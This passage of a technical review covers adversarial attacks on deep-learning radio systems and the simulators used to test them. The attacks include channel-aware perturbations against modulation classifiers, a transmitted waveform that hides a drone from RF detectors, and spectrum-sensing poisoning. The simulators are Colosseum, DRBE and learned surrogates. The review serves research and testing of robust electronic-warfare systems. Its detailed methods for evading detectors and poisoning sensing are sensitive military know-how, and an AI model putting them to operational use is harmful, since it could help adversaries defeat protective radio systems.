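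Denser modulation schemes place their symbols closer together, so a smaller perturbation turns one into another. With eight phases, perturbations strong enough to bring the classifier's accuracy below 20 per cent caused bit errors even without noise, and the message would have needed an error-correcting code. With a 16-point grid, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16 per cent of the bits without noise. At the same bit error rate, the classifier was less accurate on an unperturbed signal in ordinary noise than on a signal with these strong perturbations.

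The 2018 attack had cut accuracy to zero at an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, which makes the 20 per cent at a PNR of 2 dB look weak. The comparison is rough because Flowers and colleagues used a simpler attack, measured noise per symbol, and obtained this figure for a single scheme. But part of the gap is probably because Sadeghi and Larsson's attacker knew the receiver's noise in advance. In one two-phase example, noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct answer on average, but a four-phase example did not recover.

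Small errors in the eavesdropper's estimates of the signal's frequency and start time also made the attack less effective. A frequency error of 0.1 per cent of the sampling rate, which turns the signal by about 46 degrees over a window, raised the classifier's accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 per cent. Starting the window four samples late raised it by about 20 per cent for a perturbation 12 dB below the signal. These errors made little difference on clean signals. Flowers and colleagues still conclude that the attack usually harms the eavesdropper more than the sender, but the sender may have to use more power or send the message more slowly.

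### Attacks fitted to the channel

Kim and colleagues gave the attacker a separate antenna. They kept the 2016 network and the RadioML 2016.10A dataset, and tested mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. Their simulated channel included urban path loss, shadowing by obstacles, and Rayleigh fading, a standard statistical model of many overlapping reflections. At low PNR, the 2018 attack barely reduced accuracy, because the channel had changed the perturbation's size and phase. The paper plots accuracy against PNR but gives no accuracy figures in the text. An earlier conference paper by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), had found the same for a single receiver.

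An attacker that knows the channel can correct for it. Dividing each sample of the perturbation by the channel's multiplier makes it arrive in the intended direction, but this did not work very well because it puts most of the power where the channel is weakest. A better method is to multiply each sample by the complex conjugate of the channel's multiplier, which is the same multiplier with its angle reversed. This also corrects the phases, but it puts more of the power where the channel is strong.

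Suppose the gradient is equally strong at two samples, and the channel passes the first at full amplitude but the second at a tenth. Dividing the gradient by the channel puts 99 per cent of the attack's power into the second sample, whereas multiplying puts 99 per cent into the first. For the same total power, multiplying makes the linear estimate of the damage about five times as large. In the simulations, attacks that multiplied by the channel significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy, and a version that accepted any wrong label beat the other designs at most of the PNRs tested.

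That advantage depends on the channel changing within a single window. If the multiplier stays constant, dividing and multiplying produce the same perturbation once the attacker scales it to its power limit. In the 128 microseconds of a RadioML window, a vehicle moving at 30 metres per second covers about 4 millimetres, or a little over 1 per cent of a wavelength at 1 gigahertz, so the real multiplier would hardly change. The model also leaves out late reflections that smear one sample into the next. The basic finding that an attack has to allow for the channel's phase doesn't depend on either simplification.

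Exact knowledge of the channel is a demanding assumption, so Kim and colleagues tested attackers with less information, using universal perturbations and perturbations averaged over many simulated channels. An attacker that knew the channel exactly, but had only 40 recordings of typical inputs, did better than one that knew the exact input but only the channel's statistics. An attacker that knew neither the channel nor the input exactly, and worked from a substitute network of the same design as the target, performed about as well as the one with the exact input and channel statistics. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack did no better at high PNR than the attack that ignored the channel.

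This is a serious obstacle in electronic warfare. Radios commonly estimate a channel from a known signal sent through it. A receiver that only listens transmits nothing for the attacker to measure, and it doesn't report what it receives.

### Several receivers and several antennas

A perturbation fitted to one receiver also works poorly against another. In the simulation with two receivers, an attack designed for the first had no effect on the second. The two classifiers had the same architecture but different training data, so the channel was not the only difference between them. However, perturbations had transferred between separately trained networks in other tests, so the channel is the more likely cause.

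To fool both at once, the attacker adds together the gradients of the two classifiers, each corrected for its own channel, and transmits one perturbation along the combined direction. This joint design beat a weighted sum of two finished attacks at every PNR tested. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same statistics. When one fading channel had twice the variance of the other, the best split gave two thirds of the weight to the weaker one. The attacker needs to know every receiver's channel and classifier, so a defender who adds receivers makes its task harder. (Kim and colleagues also propose a certified defence, based on training with added noise.)

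*Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) examines whether extra antennas help an attacker whose total power stays the same. Several uncoordinated attackers with one antenna each did no better than a single attacker. A second antenna on one attacker brought little or no benefit when the attacker divided its power in proportion to each channel's strength. Giving more power to the weaker channel made the attack less effective than using one antenna.

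One method that did work well was to transmit each sample from whichever antenna had the strongest channel. Accuracy fell further with each antenna added, although the benefit shrank at high PNR. This result depends even more on rapid fading than the single-antenna result does. If the channel were constant, the same antenna would be strongest for the whole window, and the method would reduce to picking the best antenna once. Kim and colleagues tested that simpler choice with perfect foresight about which antenna would do the most damage, and it only slightly outperformed a single antenna.

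### Trials with real transmissions

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, sent perturbed signals between two software-controlled radios in a laboratory. They placed the radios 4 to 16 feet apart with a clear line of sight, and ran one more test at 16 feet with the direct path blocked. The target was a deep network trained on the 24 modulation schemes in RadioML, which classified clean signals above 10 dB with 82.5 per cent accuracy. The Navy funded the work, and the paper presents the perturbation as a way for a radio to hide from jammers and interceptors.

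Computing a new perturbation for each window takes too long for a working radio, so Sandler and colleagues used universal perturbations and a variant with one stored waveform for each modulation scheme. The transmitter only has to add the stored waveform to its signal. They rotated the example signals by random angles while designing the perturbations, and found this step crucial for transmission over a real channel. This fits the cosine rule, since a perturbation designed for one phase fails at many others.

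At 4 feet, the classifier's accuracy was 5.4 per cent lower than in simulation on clean signals and 3.7 per cent lower on perturbed ones. If these are percentage points, the accuracy lost to the attack was only 1.7 points smaller over the air than in simulation. Over the remaining distances the signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent with or without the attack. Neither random noise of the same strength nor the perturbation with its samples shuffled had much effect.

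To test decoding separately, they generated their own signals with known bits. A perturbation 14 dB below the signal raised the bit error rate by less than one percentage point compared with noise of equal power. That is better for the sender than what Flowers and colleagues had found for dense schemes, but the perturbation was much weaker relative to the signal.

In another trial, one radio sent the perturbation while the other both sent and received the ordinary signal. The timing between the two transmissions was random, but the attack became only moderately less effective. Of the tests, this one is closest to an attack by an independent transmitter.

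In all of these trials, however, a cable synchronized the radios' clocks, so their carrier frequencies matched. The radios operated at 5 gigahertz, where a clock error of one part in a million shifts the carrier by 5 kilohertz. At ten million samples a second, this shift would rotate the phase of a perturbation from a separate transmitter by about half a cycle within one window of 1,024 samples. Randomly rotating a perturbation during its design prepares it for an unknown but constant phase, but not necessarily for one that drifts this fast. The RadioML signals were also very clean, with SNRs above 25 dB. In the researchers' simulations, adding enough noise eliminated the advantage of both kinds of stored perturbation over plain noise.

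Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked a different kind of model, one that turns the radio signals in a band into a spectrogram, then uses a network designed for photographs to draw a box around each drone's transmissions and name the type. They trained five of these networks on recordings of four types of drone. They then computed an I/Q waveform meant to hide one type and leave the others visible. The waveform had about a tenth of the power of the drone's own signal.

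They designed this waveform on substitute detectors, which had the same five architectures as the detectors under attack but different training recordings. In the physical trial, an independent transmitter sent it in an office, with the drones 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The target drone was a Mavic 2 Zoom. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2 and 9.6 per cent of its signals. Under attack, they missed at least 99.5 per cent in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and between 71.5 and 90.7 per cent in the other four. They missed up to 14.7 per cent of the other drones' signals without the attack and up to 18.3 per cent with it.

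Gazit and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept. The drones were switched on but idle, the distances were fixed, and the target stayed on one channel. The team adjusted the transmitter until the perturbation reached the receiver at the strength used in the digital tests. The trial therefore shows that the waveform still works with real hardware, unknown phase and unsynchronised timing, but not that an attacker could deliver enough power from a useful distance. The team did not compare the perturbation with random noise in the physical trial, although noise of the same power had almost no effect when they added it digitally.

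The use of spectrograms, which usually drop the phase, may partly explain such a strong result. Without phase information, the attacker's waveform looks the same whatever its phase on arrival, except where it overlaps the drone's signal in both time and frequency. The attacker doesn't have this advantage against a classifier that works directly on I/Q samples.

### Overestimate or upper bound

This work can be read as showing that digital tests exaggerate the danger. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, support that reading with evidence from Wi-Fi sensing, in which a model recognises people or their movements from the way their bodies alter the channel. They tested five architectures on four public datasets, with and without limits that keep a perturbation physically plausible. The limits greatly reduced the attacks' success rates and increased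 the computation needed. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks "substantially overestimate" vulnerability over the air.

Their evidence comes from stored data, so it depends on how well the chosen limits describe real attackers. It also concerns Wi-Fi sensing models, whose input is the receiver's estimate of the channel, whereas a modulation classifier takes the signal itself. Still, the simulations by Kim and colleagues point to the same conclusion, since the 2018 attack had almost no effect at low PNR once they included a channel between the attacker and the receiver.

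The other reading treats a digital result as an upper bound, a limit that real attackers can approach but not exceed. In the multi-antenna paper, Kim and colleagues use "upper bound" for an attacker with full information, compared with attackers who know less. An upper bound can be far too high and still be correct, so evidence that digital results overestimate the damage doesn't refute this reading. Someone with access to the stored samples could add exactly the same numbers that a transmitted perturbation adds on arrival. The best digital attack must therefore do at least as much damage as the best transmitted one, provided that the classifier starts from the same received signal and both perturbations have the same power at the receiver.

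Published tests don't reliably meet those conditions. They report the best attack that a particular method found, which may not be the best one possible. Flowers and colleagues found that stronger perturbations sometimes fooled the classifier less often on the 16-point grid. An attacker allowed more power could still use the weaker perturbation, so their method must have missed better attacks.

The received signal also differs between simulation and over-the-air transmission. In the trial by Sandler and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 3.7 per cent lower over the air than in simulation, because the real channel weakened the classifier as well as the attack. The simulated accuracy was therefore too optimistic as a worst case. The attack alone did slightly less damage over the air, so the simulation did give an upper bound on that damage in this trial.

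The tester chooses the power limit. A PNR of 0 dB keeps a perturbation hard to notice, but an opponent that is close or doesn't mind being noticed can exceed it. A test that feeds samples straight into a classifier doesn't cover attacks on the earlier stages of a receiver, which find the signal and tune to it.

There is less evidence that attackers approach the limit. Sandler and colleagues showed that stored perturbations keep most of their effect over a few metres. In their simulations, though, perturbations tailored to each window were generally more damaging, and they still worked when noise added later was as strong as the perturbation. These tailored attacks set the digital limit, but they took too long to compute for live transmission. The drone trial doesn't settle the matter either, because its digital and physical results use different measures. The digital results use average precision,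 which reflects how well a detector ranks true signals above false ones across confidence thresholds, while the physical results count the signals missed at a single threshold. A detector whose confidence in every drone fell just below that threshold would miss them all but could still score well on average precision.

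## Simulators and emulators of the radio environment

Whether a simulated attack is a good guide to a transmitted one depends largely on what the simulator leaves out. A simulator of an EW engagement has to represent the emitters, their movement, the path of each signal, the receiver's electronics and the opponent's behaviour. Engineers simplify all of these to limit the computation.

### Emitters, movement and reflections

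*Real-time Digital RF Emulation* (DeLude, Driscoll and colleagues, 2024) describes how to emulate a scene with one radar and one reflecting object, such as an aircraft. The emulator multiplies the radar's waveform by the antenna's gain in the direction of the aircraft. It then weakens the signal according to distance, delays it by the travel time, and shifts its frequency to account for relative motion. At the aircraft, it applies a scattering profile, which gives the strength of the reflection for each pair of incoming and outgoing angles. The echo goes through the same steps on the way back.

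This model keeps antenna gain constant across the signal's bandwidth. Real antenna patterns vary with frequency, so a very wide signal would arrive with a slightly different spectrum from the simulated one. The model also treats every wave as flat when it reaches an object, which is accurate at ordinary distances but not for two antennas on the same mast.

Motion stretches or compresses the whole signal in time. DeLude and colleagues replace the stretch with a frequency shift, which is much easier to compute:

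$$s\big((1-u)\,t\big) \approx s(t)\,\exp(-2\pi i\,u f_c\,t).$$

Here $s(t)$ is the signal, $u$ is the speed at which the two objects move apart divided by the speed of light, $f_c$ is the carrier frequency and $i$ is the square root of −1. For an aircraft receding at 300 metres per second and a carrier of 10 gigahertz, the shift is 10 kilohertz. The approximation ignores the stretching of the signal in time, here one part in a million, which adds up to one nanosecond after a millisecond. That is half a sample for a signal sampled 500 million times a second, and negligible for a narrowband signal. A simulator can reset the delay before the error grows.

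Reflections account for most of the computing cost. With $M$ objects there are about $M^2$ pairs, and a signal between any pair can bounce off each of the others, so the conventional method needs on the order of $M^3$ operations per sample. In the second part of the same work, Mukherjee, Mao and colleagues (2024) reduce this by writing the strength of a reflection as a product, $\alpha(\theta_{\text{in}})\,\beta(\theta_{\text{out}})$, with one factor for the incoming angle and one for the outgoing angle. Each object can then add up everything that reaches it once,

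$$v(t) = \sum_m \alpha(\theta_m)\, s_m(t),$$

and reuse the sum $v(t)$ for every outgoing direction. With 200 objects, a simple count gives 200³, or 8 million, operations per sample for the old method and 2 × 200², or 80,000, for the new one. That matches the hundredfold saving that DeLude and colleagues report.

The assumption behind this saving, which DeLude and colleagues call mild, rules out some ordinary objects. A flat metal plate, for example, reflects a wave mainly toward the side opposite the one it came from. If a single reflecting point represents the plate, a product of two factors can't reproduce this behavior, because the direction of the strongest reflection would be the same for every incoming wave. A test of a jammer that bounces its signal off a building could therefore get the strength of the reflected signal badly wrong.

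### Statistical fading or ray tracing

A simulator can draw the channel at random from a statistical distribution such as Rayleigh fading, which Kim and colleagues used. This takes little compute and gives as many channels as the tester wants, but they don't represent any particular place. If the program draws each number independently, the channel also changes unrealistically fast, as it did in Kim and colleagues' simulations, and two receivers a few centimetres apart get unrelated channels.

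*High Fidelity RF Clutter Modeling and Simulation* (2022) describes a statistical model that computes radar echoes from the ground for a chosen location. Engineers load the result onto programmable chips, which process the radar's transmissions in real time. A laboratory can then test the radar against simulated terrain where test flights would be impossible.

Ray tracing builds a scenario from a map of the site. *Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues, 2023) describes CaST, a set of tools that does this. The user obtains a three-dimensional model of the site, for instance from OpenStreetMap, assigns materials to its surfaces, and sets each radio's position, route, antenna and power. Ray-tracing software then follows the signal paths between each pair of radios and records each path's delay, strength and phase at regular intervals.

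The accuracy of the simulated channel is limited by the map and the material data. One of the two ray tracers that Villa and colleagues mention lets the user set materials only for the terrain and the buildings, so a metal shutter gets the same properties as the wall around it. The output is also too detailed for an emulator to process in real time, so CaST groups similar paths until at most four remain, with delays that are multiples of 10 nanoseconds, or 3 metres of travel. A classifier trained only on such channels gets no examples of signals that arrive by more than four paths. A busy street has many more than four reflecting surfaces, though whether the limit matters will depend on the classifier and the site.

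The emulator that runs these scenarios also simplifies time by loading a new channel every millisecond and holding it constant in between. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second covers 3 centimetres in that time, a tenth of a wavelength at 1 gigahertz, which can shift the phase by 36 degrees. The phase of a real channel would shift gradually, but in the emulator it jumps at each update. An attacker that measures the channel just after an update therefore has a perfect estimate for the rest of the millisecond, which makes a phase-sensitive attack somewhat easier than it would be over a real channel.

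### Receivers and opponents

A pure software simulation models the receiver with formulas for noise, clock drift and distortion. Using real radios adds undocumented faults, but the test covers only those radios, and a classifier may do worse on another manufacturer's.

The opponent is often a script, such as a jammer that transmits on channel 3 for ten seconds and then moves to channel 7. This kind of test is easy to repeat and explain, but it covers only tactics its author thought of, and a learning system that meets the same script many times may simply learn the script. An opponent that learns can find tactics nobody wrote down. But when it fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the system under test is robust or the opponent trained badly. It helps to repeat the training from different starting points, and to save the strongest opponent and run it unchanged against each new version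 of the system. A learning opponent will also exploit any simulator error that helps it.

### Colosseum

DARPA and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the emulator Colosseum for the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a contest between teams of radios that had to share spectrum. DARPA (2019) announced that Colosseum would move to Northeastern University in Boston after the final, through a National Science Foundation programme for shared wireless laboratories.

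Bonati, Johari and colleagues (2021), in *Colosseum*, describe the hardware. There are 128 user nodes, each a server with a graphics processor and a software-controlled radio that works between 10 megahertz and 6 gigahertz. A cable connects each radio to a partner inside the emulator, so there are 256 radios in all. The partner radio digitises the signal, and programmable chips compute what each node should receive:

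$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i * h_{i,j}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the signal from node $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the channel from node $i$ to node $j$, and $*$ denotes convolution, which adds up delayed, scaled and phase-rotated copies of the signal. The sum runs over every transmitter, so a jammer affects every receiver, each through its own channel.

Colosseum's documentation advertises tests with up to 256 radio nodes and 256 × 256 channels but lists only 128 user nodes. The larger number probably comes from counting the two transmit-and-receive boards in each user radio separately.

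The emulated area is limited to one square kilometre. Each channel has 512 slots spaced 10 nanoseconds apart, for a maximum delay of 5.12 microseconds. Radio waves travel about 1.5 kilometres in that time, slightly more than the diagonal of the square. Only four of the 512 slots can hold an echo, because scenarios with more would take too much computation and storage. The bandwidth is up to 80 megahertz.

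In 2021 Bonati and colleagues planned to extend the area Colosseum emulates to 100 by 100 kilometres, add directional antennas, and support bandwidths of up to 2 gigahertz. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) still lists an area of one square kilometre and a bandwidth of 80 megahertz. Northeastern University's *Experimental Facilities* page includes Colosseum among its working laboratories, and outside researchers can reserve time on it remotely.

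These limits make Colosseum much better suited to communications than to radar. One of its scenarios places 50 radios in downtown Austin, Texas, in five squads, each with nine pedestrians and a drone, and the traffic grows from voice to video over 15 minutes. A tester could add a jammer to such a scene, and Villa and colleagues report that their group has connected a proprietary jammer and a radar waveform to the system. But the original design assumes antennas that radiate equally in all directions, whereas most radars sweep or steer a narrow beam. Colosseum also cannot emulate an aircraft 50 kilometres away.

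The channels for a scenario are computed in advance, so a jammer can respond to its target by changing its signal but not by moving closer. The user nodes also share a time and frequency reference, like the cabled radios of Sandler and colleagues, so an attacker's carrier frequency matches the victim's unless the tester adds an offset.

### The Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator

DARPA started the Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator (DRBE) programme in 2019 to build a virtual test range for radar and EW equipment. DARPA's *Architecting a New Breed of High Performance Computing for Virtual Training Environments* (2019) explains why existing computers weren't suitable. Graphics processors do a great deal of arithmetic but take too long to return each result, while programmable chips respond quickly but can't do enough arithmetic. DARPA's programme page, *DRBE*, lists goals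 of at least ten quadrillion operations per second and an end-to-end delay of less than ten microseconds.

An example from Mukherjee and colleagues shows how computing demand can reach that size. Emulating 200 interacting objects at a bandwidth of 2 gigahertz with the conventional method takes 200³ operations for each of 2 billion samples a second, or 16 quadrillion operations per second. This figure is not a specification of DRBE.

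The processing delay matters because the emulator has to return each signal when it would have arrived in reality. It holds the signal in memory for the travel time minus its own processing time. If processing takes 5 microseconds, the emulator can't represent a path shorter than 1.5 kilometres, because the signal would come out late. Such an emulator could simulate a missile battery 40 kilometres from an aircraft, but not a decoy on a cable 100 metres behind the aircraft.

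*Off to the races* (DARPA, 2025) calls DRBE the world's largest high-fidelity, real-time virtual radio test range. It runs on a wafer-scale processor, a single chip about as large as the silicon disc that manufacturers normally cut into many small chips. Cerebras, which makes these processors, was carrying out the programme's third phase in 2025. Unlike Colosseum, DRBE is designed for radar and EW systems that respond to one another in a closed loop. The programme page and the announcement don't give the finished system's number of platforms, bandwidth or measured delay, so outsiders can't compare it with Colosseum or check the claim about its size.

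In an interview with Defense News (2025), programme manager Anna Tauke-Pedretti said the system fills a few server racks and needs extra infrastructure for power and cooling. DARPA planned to move the first system to a Navy laboratory in late 2025. It also wanted to connect hundreds of wafer-scale computers by optical links for larger scenarios.

More detailed figures exist for two prototypes that the programme funded at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Mukherjee and colleagues built a custom chip that emulates a scene of four objects, with a bandwidth of 518 megahertz and a processing delay of 0.24 microseconds. Light travels 72 metres in that time, but the shortest distance they emulated was 670 metres. Emulating the longest, 9.5 kilometres, requires holding each sample for about 16,400 clock cycles. A version on programmable chips handled nine objects (two transmitters, a receiver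 and six reflectors) at 215 megahertz and distances up to 27.3 kilometres. Both prototypes have far more bandwidth than Colosseum but handle far fewer objects.

### Threat simulators that transmit

Colosseum and DRBE keep their signals inside cables and computers. A threat simulator transmits radio signals over the air that imitate an enemy system's, so the tester doesn't have to model the air, the terrain or the antenna on the receiving aircraft. The main source of error is then the imitation, because its accuracy depends on what intelligence agencies know about the enemy's equipment.

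Angry Kitten, an American jamming pod carried by aircraft, began as a training device of this kind. A Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division article, distributed by the military media service DVIDS (2026), traces its history. In 2013 the Air Force squadrons that play the enemy at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada needed better jamming pods. The Georgia Tech Research Institute had developed the core technology, and the Navy centre packaged it for flight. The pods first flew in 2017. Their antenna covers cracked at high speed, and the Air Force grounded all the pods until engineers had redesigned the covers.

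The pod uses dedicated hardware for speed and bandwidth, and software for more complex decisions. Government programmers can change its jamming techniques in days instead of waiting months for a contractor. This helps adversarial testing because a team can observe how a radar or classifier responds and return with a revised attack in the same week. In 2025, operators at a reserve forces test centre in Tucson, Arizona, were sending updates to the pod in real time. The article describes people, rather than a learning model, writing and adjusting these techniques.

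The Air Force's next jammer was late, and the Tucson centre had realised that the pod could also jam real enemies. By 2024 the centre was using the pod as an operational test bed, and by March 2026 it had authorisation to take the pod to a theatre of operations.

The Navy centre argues that the realism that made Angry Kitten good for training also made it effective enough for combat. The physics and hardware are the same in both roles, but the training flights measured how well the pod jams American radars. That doesn't guarantee it can jam a foreign radar with different signal processing. The centre mentions exercises and range tests of the pod's offensive use but gives no results.

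### Learned surrogates

Detailed simulations of radars and jammers can be too slow for training an agent, which may need millions of simulated engagements. Engineers can replace part of the simulation with a surrogate, a model trained to imitate that part's outputs. For example, a surrogate might take the positions of two aircraft and the jammer's settings and predict the chance that the radar detects its target, without computing every pulse.

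DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme uses surrogates to develop software pilots for air combat beyond visual range. According to Lockheed Martin's *LM Awarded Contract to Develop Artificial Intelligence Tools for DARPA*, the company received $4.6 million in 2024 for 18 months of work on surrogates of aircraft, sensors, EW and weapons. The aim is to make the government's existing models faster and more accurate. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *DARPA awards BAE Systems $4 million for tactical autonomy program* describes similar work at BAE Systems, with demonstrations planned on F-16s.

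A surrogate can be accurate on average and still mislead an agent that trains against it. Suppose an agent has 100 tactics that each succeed half the time, and the surrogate's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 62 or 63 per cent on average. The agent picks that tactic, and the tester records an advantage that doesn't exist. Training searches through far more than 100 possibilities. In a real surrogate, similar tactics also tend to have similar errors, so the agent can move step by step towards the region where the surrogate is most wrong, in a process that closely resembles an unintended gradient attack on a classifier.

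In an EW test, this can produce false alarms and false reassurance. An artificial opponent may defeat a jammer with a manoeuvre that works only in the surrogate. It may also miss a real weakness, because a surrogate trained on typical engagements tends not to reproduce faults that appear only under rare conditions. Testers can catch false alarms by rerunning the opponent's best tactics in the original simulation or on real equipment. Missed weaknesses are harder to catch because there is no suspicious result to rerun.

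Another approach is to have the surrogate estimate its own uncertainty and to update the surrogate with new measurements as they arrive. DARPA's *CyPhER Forge*, a programme on military testing in general, combines both ideas with an automated agent that chooses which physical tests to run next. It aims to cut the number of test points by a factor of ten. The uncertainty estimates can be wrong too, particularly in conditions far from the training data.

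### Checking a simulator against measurements

Villa and colleagues validated their work in stages, first testing their measuring tool on two radios connected by a short cable with 30 dB of attenuation. The tool measured a loss of 34.06 dB, and they attributed the extra 4 dB to the cable and other components.

They then used the tool to measure channels inside Colosseum. One node repeatedly transmits a known sequence of 255 bits, and another records what it receives. Software slides the known sequence along the recording and calculates how well the two match at each position. Each copy of the signal produces a peak, whose position gives the delay of that path and whose height gives its strength. Comparing the peaks with the intended channel reveals errors in the emulator, but not in the map or the ray tracing, because those were used to produce the intended channel.

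To check the scenario itself, they recreated Arena, a real laboratory with 64 antennas hanging from an office ceiling, in Colosseum. In both places, they ran the same cellular software and a test in which a jammer disrupted Wi-Fi. They report an average similarity of up to 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for the ratio of signal to interference and noise, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The measure behind these numbers, normalised cross-correlation, compares shapes more than levels. For two series $x$ and $y$, its plain form is

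$$\frac{\sum x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum x_k^2 \,\sum y_k^2}}.$$

If the real throughput were a steady 10, 10, 10, 10 and the emulated throughput 4, 6, 4, 6, the similarity score would be 0.98, even though the emulated network was half as fast. A high score is therefore encouraging but should come with the average error in megabits per second or decibels.

Throughput is also a weak test of an emulator's accuracy. A Wi-Fi receiver corrects the phase of each packet before decoding it, so an emulator could get the phase wrong and still reproduce the throughput. The same error could ruin a computed perturbation. The most direct validation for adversarial work is to run the same attack in simulation and over the air and compare the damage. Sandler and colleagues did this at a distance of 4 feet, and the two results differed by less than two points.

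### From synthetic training data to captured signals

A classifier trained on simulated signals may be less accurate on real ones, even when no one is attacking it. To measure this loss properly, a team would train two classifiers of the same design, one on synthetic signals and the other on captured signals, and test both on the same new recordings. The difference between their scores is the accuracy lost by training on synthetic signals. Comparing one classifier's scores on simulated and captured signals is easier, but the captured signals may be harder to classify, which would also lower the score.

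In the trial by Sandler and colleagues, the classifier was 5.4 per cent less accurate on clean signals over the air than in simulation. That probably understates the usual loss, because they transmitted signals from RadioML, the same family of data used to train the network, and only the channel and hardware were new. The training data may not have been purely synthetic either, since one edition of RadioML includes laboratory recordings.

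Mismatches can reduce performance much more, even between two simulations, as happened in tests by Wu and colleagues when more pulses were missing or stray. Training on deliberately varied data recovered about half of that loss. Such training may also help with captured signals if the variations include the faults of real receivers, although the tests used radar pulses, not I/Q samples.

Some learned models seem to transfer more easily. Villa and colleagues cite earlier work in which 5G control software trained in Colosseum also worked in Arena and on outdoor test networks. The controllers that Bonati and colleagues describe receive periodic reports from base stations, such as how much traffic is waiting, but not the signal itself. A small error in reproducing an echo or clock offset changes every sample that a modulation classifier receives but barely changes these reports.

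The loss also affects how testers should score an attack. Suppose a classifier is 90 per cent accurate in simulation, 70 per cent accurate on clean captured signals and 50 per cent accurate on captured signals under attack. The attack accounts for only 20 points of the 40-point drop. A team that skipped the test on clean captured signals would attribute all 40 points to the attack, including the 20 caused by the simulator's errors.

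## Tests of models that share and manage spectrum

A tester can score a modulation classifier one window at a time, because its output for one window doesn't affect the next window. A model that manages spectrum chooses which transmitter uses which frequency, when and at what power, and it works in a closed loop. It senses the band, predicts which channels will be free, transmits on one, checks whether the message got through, and updates its estimates before transmitting again. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for protecting drone links, describes this as a loop of perception, decision and action.

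In a loop, one false observation can affect later decisions. Suppose a radio keeps an estimate $q$ of how often each channel works. After each attempt, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result $r$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$q \leftarrow q + 0.1\,(r - q).$$

Suppose a radio uses the channel with the higher estimated success rate, and it correctly estimates 0.80 for channel A and 0.75 for channel B. An attacker causes one false failure on A, which lowers the estimate for A to 0.72, so the radio moves to B. It then gets no results from A that could correct the error. It returns to A only after failures on B have lowered that channel's estimate below 0.72, and the attacker can then repeat the attack. By contrast, a classifier that mislabels one window processes the next with the same weights as before.

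### Falsifying what a transmitter senses

*Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the sensing step of this loop. The US Army Research Office funded the work. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) adds an attack on retraining and tests a defence.

The simulation has one channel and four stations at the corners of a square: a transmitter, its receiver, an attacker, and a background station that occupies the channel about 80 per cent of the time. Each time slot begins with a short sensing period, after which the transmitter's neural network uses its ten latest power readings to classify the channel as idle or busy. If the channel is classified as idle, the transmitter sends data, and the receiver ends the slot with a brief acknowledgement. In a 500-slot test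 without an attack, 95 transmissions succeeded in the 96 idle slots, a throughput of 98.96 per cent.

The attacker cannot see the target's network or its readings. It listens for acknowledgements, which it can recognise without decoding, and works out the slot length from the gaps between them. It then trains its own network to predict, from its own power readings, when an acknowledgement will follow. In testing, this network missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions and raised 8 false alarms in the other 405 slots. It is an unusual substitute model because both its inputs and its labels differ from the target's.

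Whenever the attacker's network predicts that a transmission will succeed, the attacker transmits during the sensing period. This makes the channel look busy, so the transmitter stays silent. Each false reading also remains among the transmitter's inputs for the next nine slots. Under this attack, the transmitter used only 3 of the 96 idle slots.

In the retraining attack, the attacker falsifies readings only while the transmitter collects new training data. The simulation labels each slot with the background station's true state, so some training examples pair a strong signal with the label "idle", and the transmitter learns to transmit in busy slots. Throughput falls only to 87.27 per cent, but about 40 per cent of the transmissions now fail, even without jamming. A radio in the field would rarely have the true label, and if it labelled its data from its own falsified readings, the damage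 would be different.

| Condition | Throughput in idle slots | Transmissions that succeed | Slots in which the radio transmits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.96% | 96.94% | 19.6% |
| Jamming of data | 41.67% | 40.82% | 19.6% |
| False sensing | 3.13% | 75.00% | 0.8% |
| False readings during retraining only | 87.27% | 60.76% | 31.6% |
| False readings during retraining, then false sensing | 2.72% | 75.00% | 0.8% |
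| False sensing, with the best defence setting | 76.04% | 18.07% | about 81% |

If anything, the comparison with jamming favours the jammer. Sagduyu and colleagues gave it enough energy to transmit throughout every sensing period. These periods make up a tenth of the total time, so the same energy lets it jam the data in one slot out of nine. But the poisoning attacker transmits only when it expects a success, in about a fifth of the slots. With only as much energy as that attacker uses, a jammer could block about 11 slots, and throughput would stay near 88 per cent.

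The defence corrupts the attacker's training data in return. In some of the slots where its network is most confident, the transmitter does the opposite of what the network recommends, so the attacker learns from misleading acknowledgements. As the share of such slots rises from 10 to 60 per cent, throughput under attack rises from 15.63 to 76.04 per cent. At 80 per cent, throughput falls because the transmitter's own choices have become too unreliable.

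Even with that recovery, only 18 per cent of transmissions succeed at the best setting (73 of about 404 attempts over 500 slots). A radio that ignored its sensor and transmitted in every slot would do better against this attack, with a throughput of about 99 per cent and a success rate of about 19 per cent. Both approaches interfere heavily with the background station, which sensing is supposed to prevent. Sagduyu and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that the receiver send misleading acknowledgements instead, coordinated by a one-bit flag from the transmitter.

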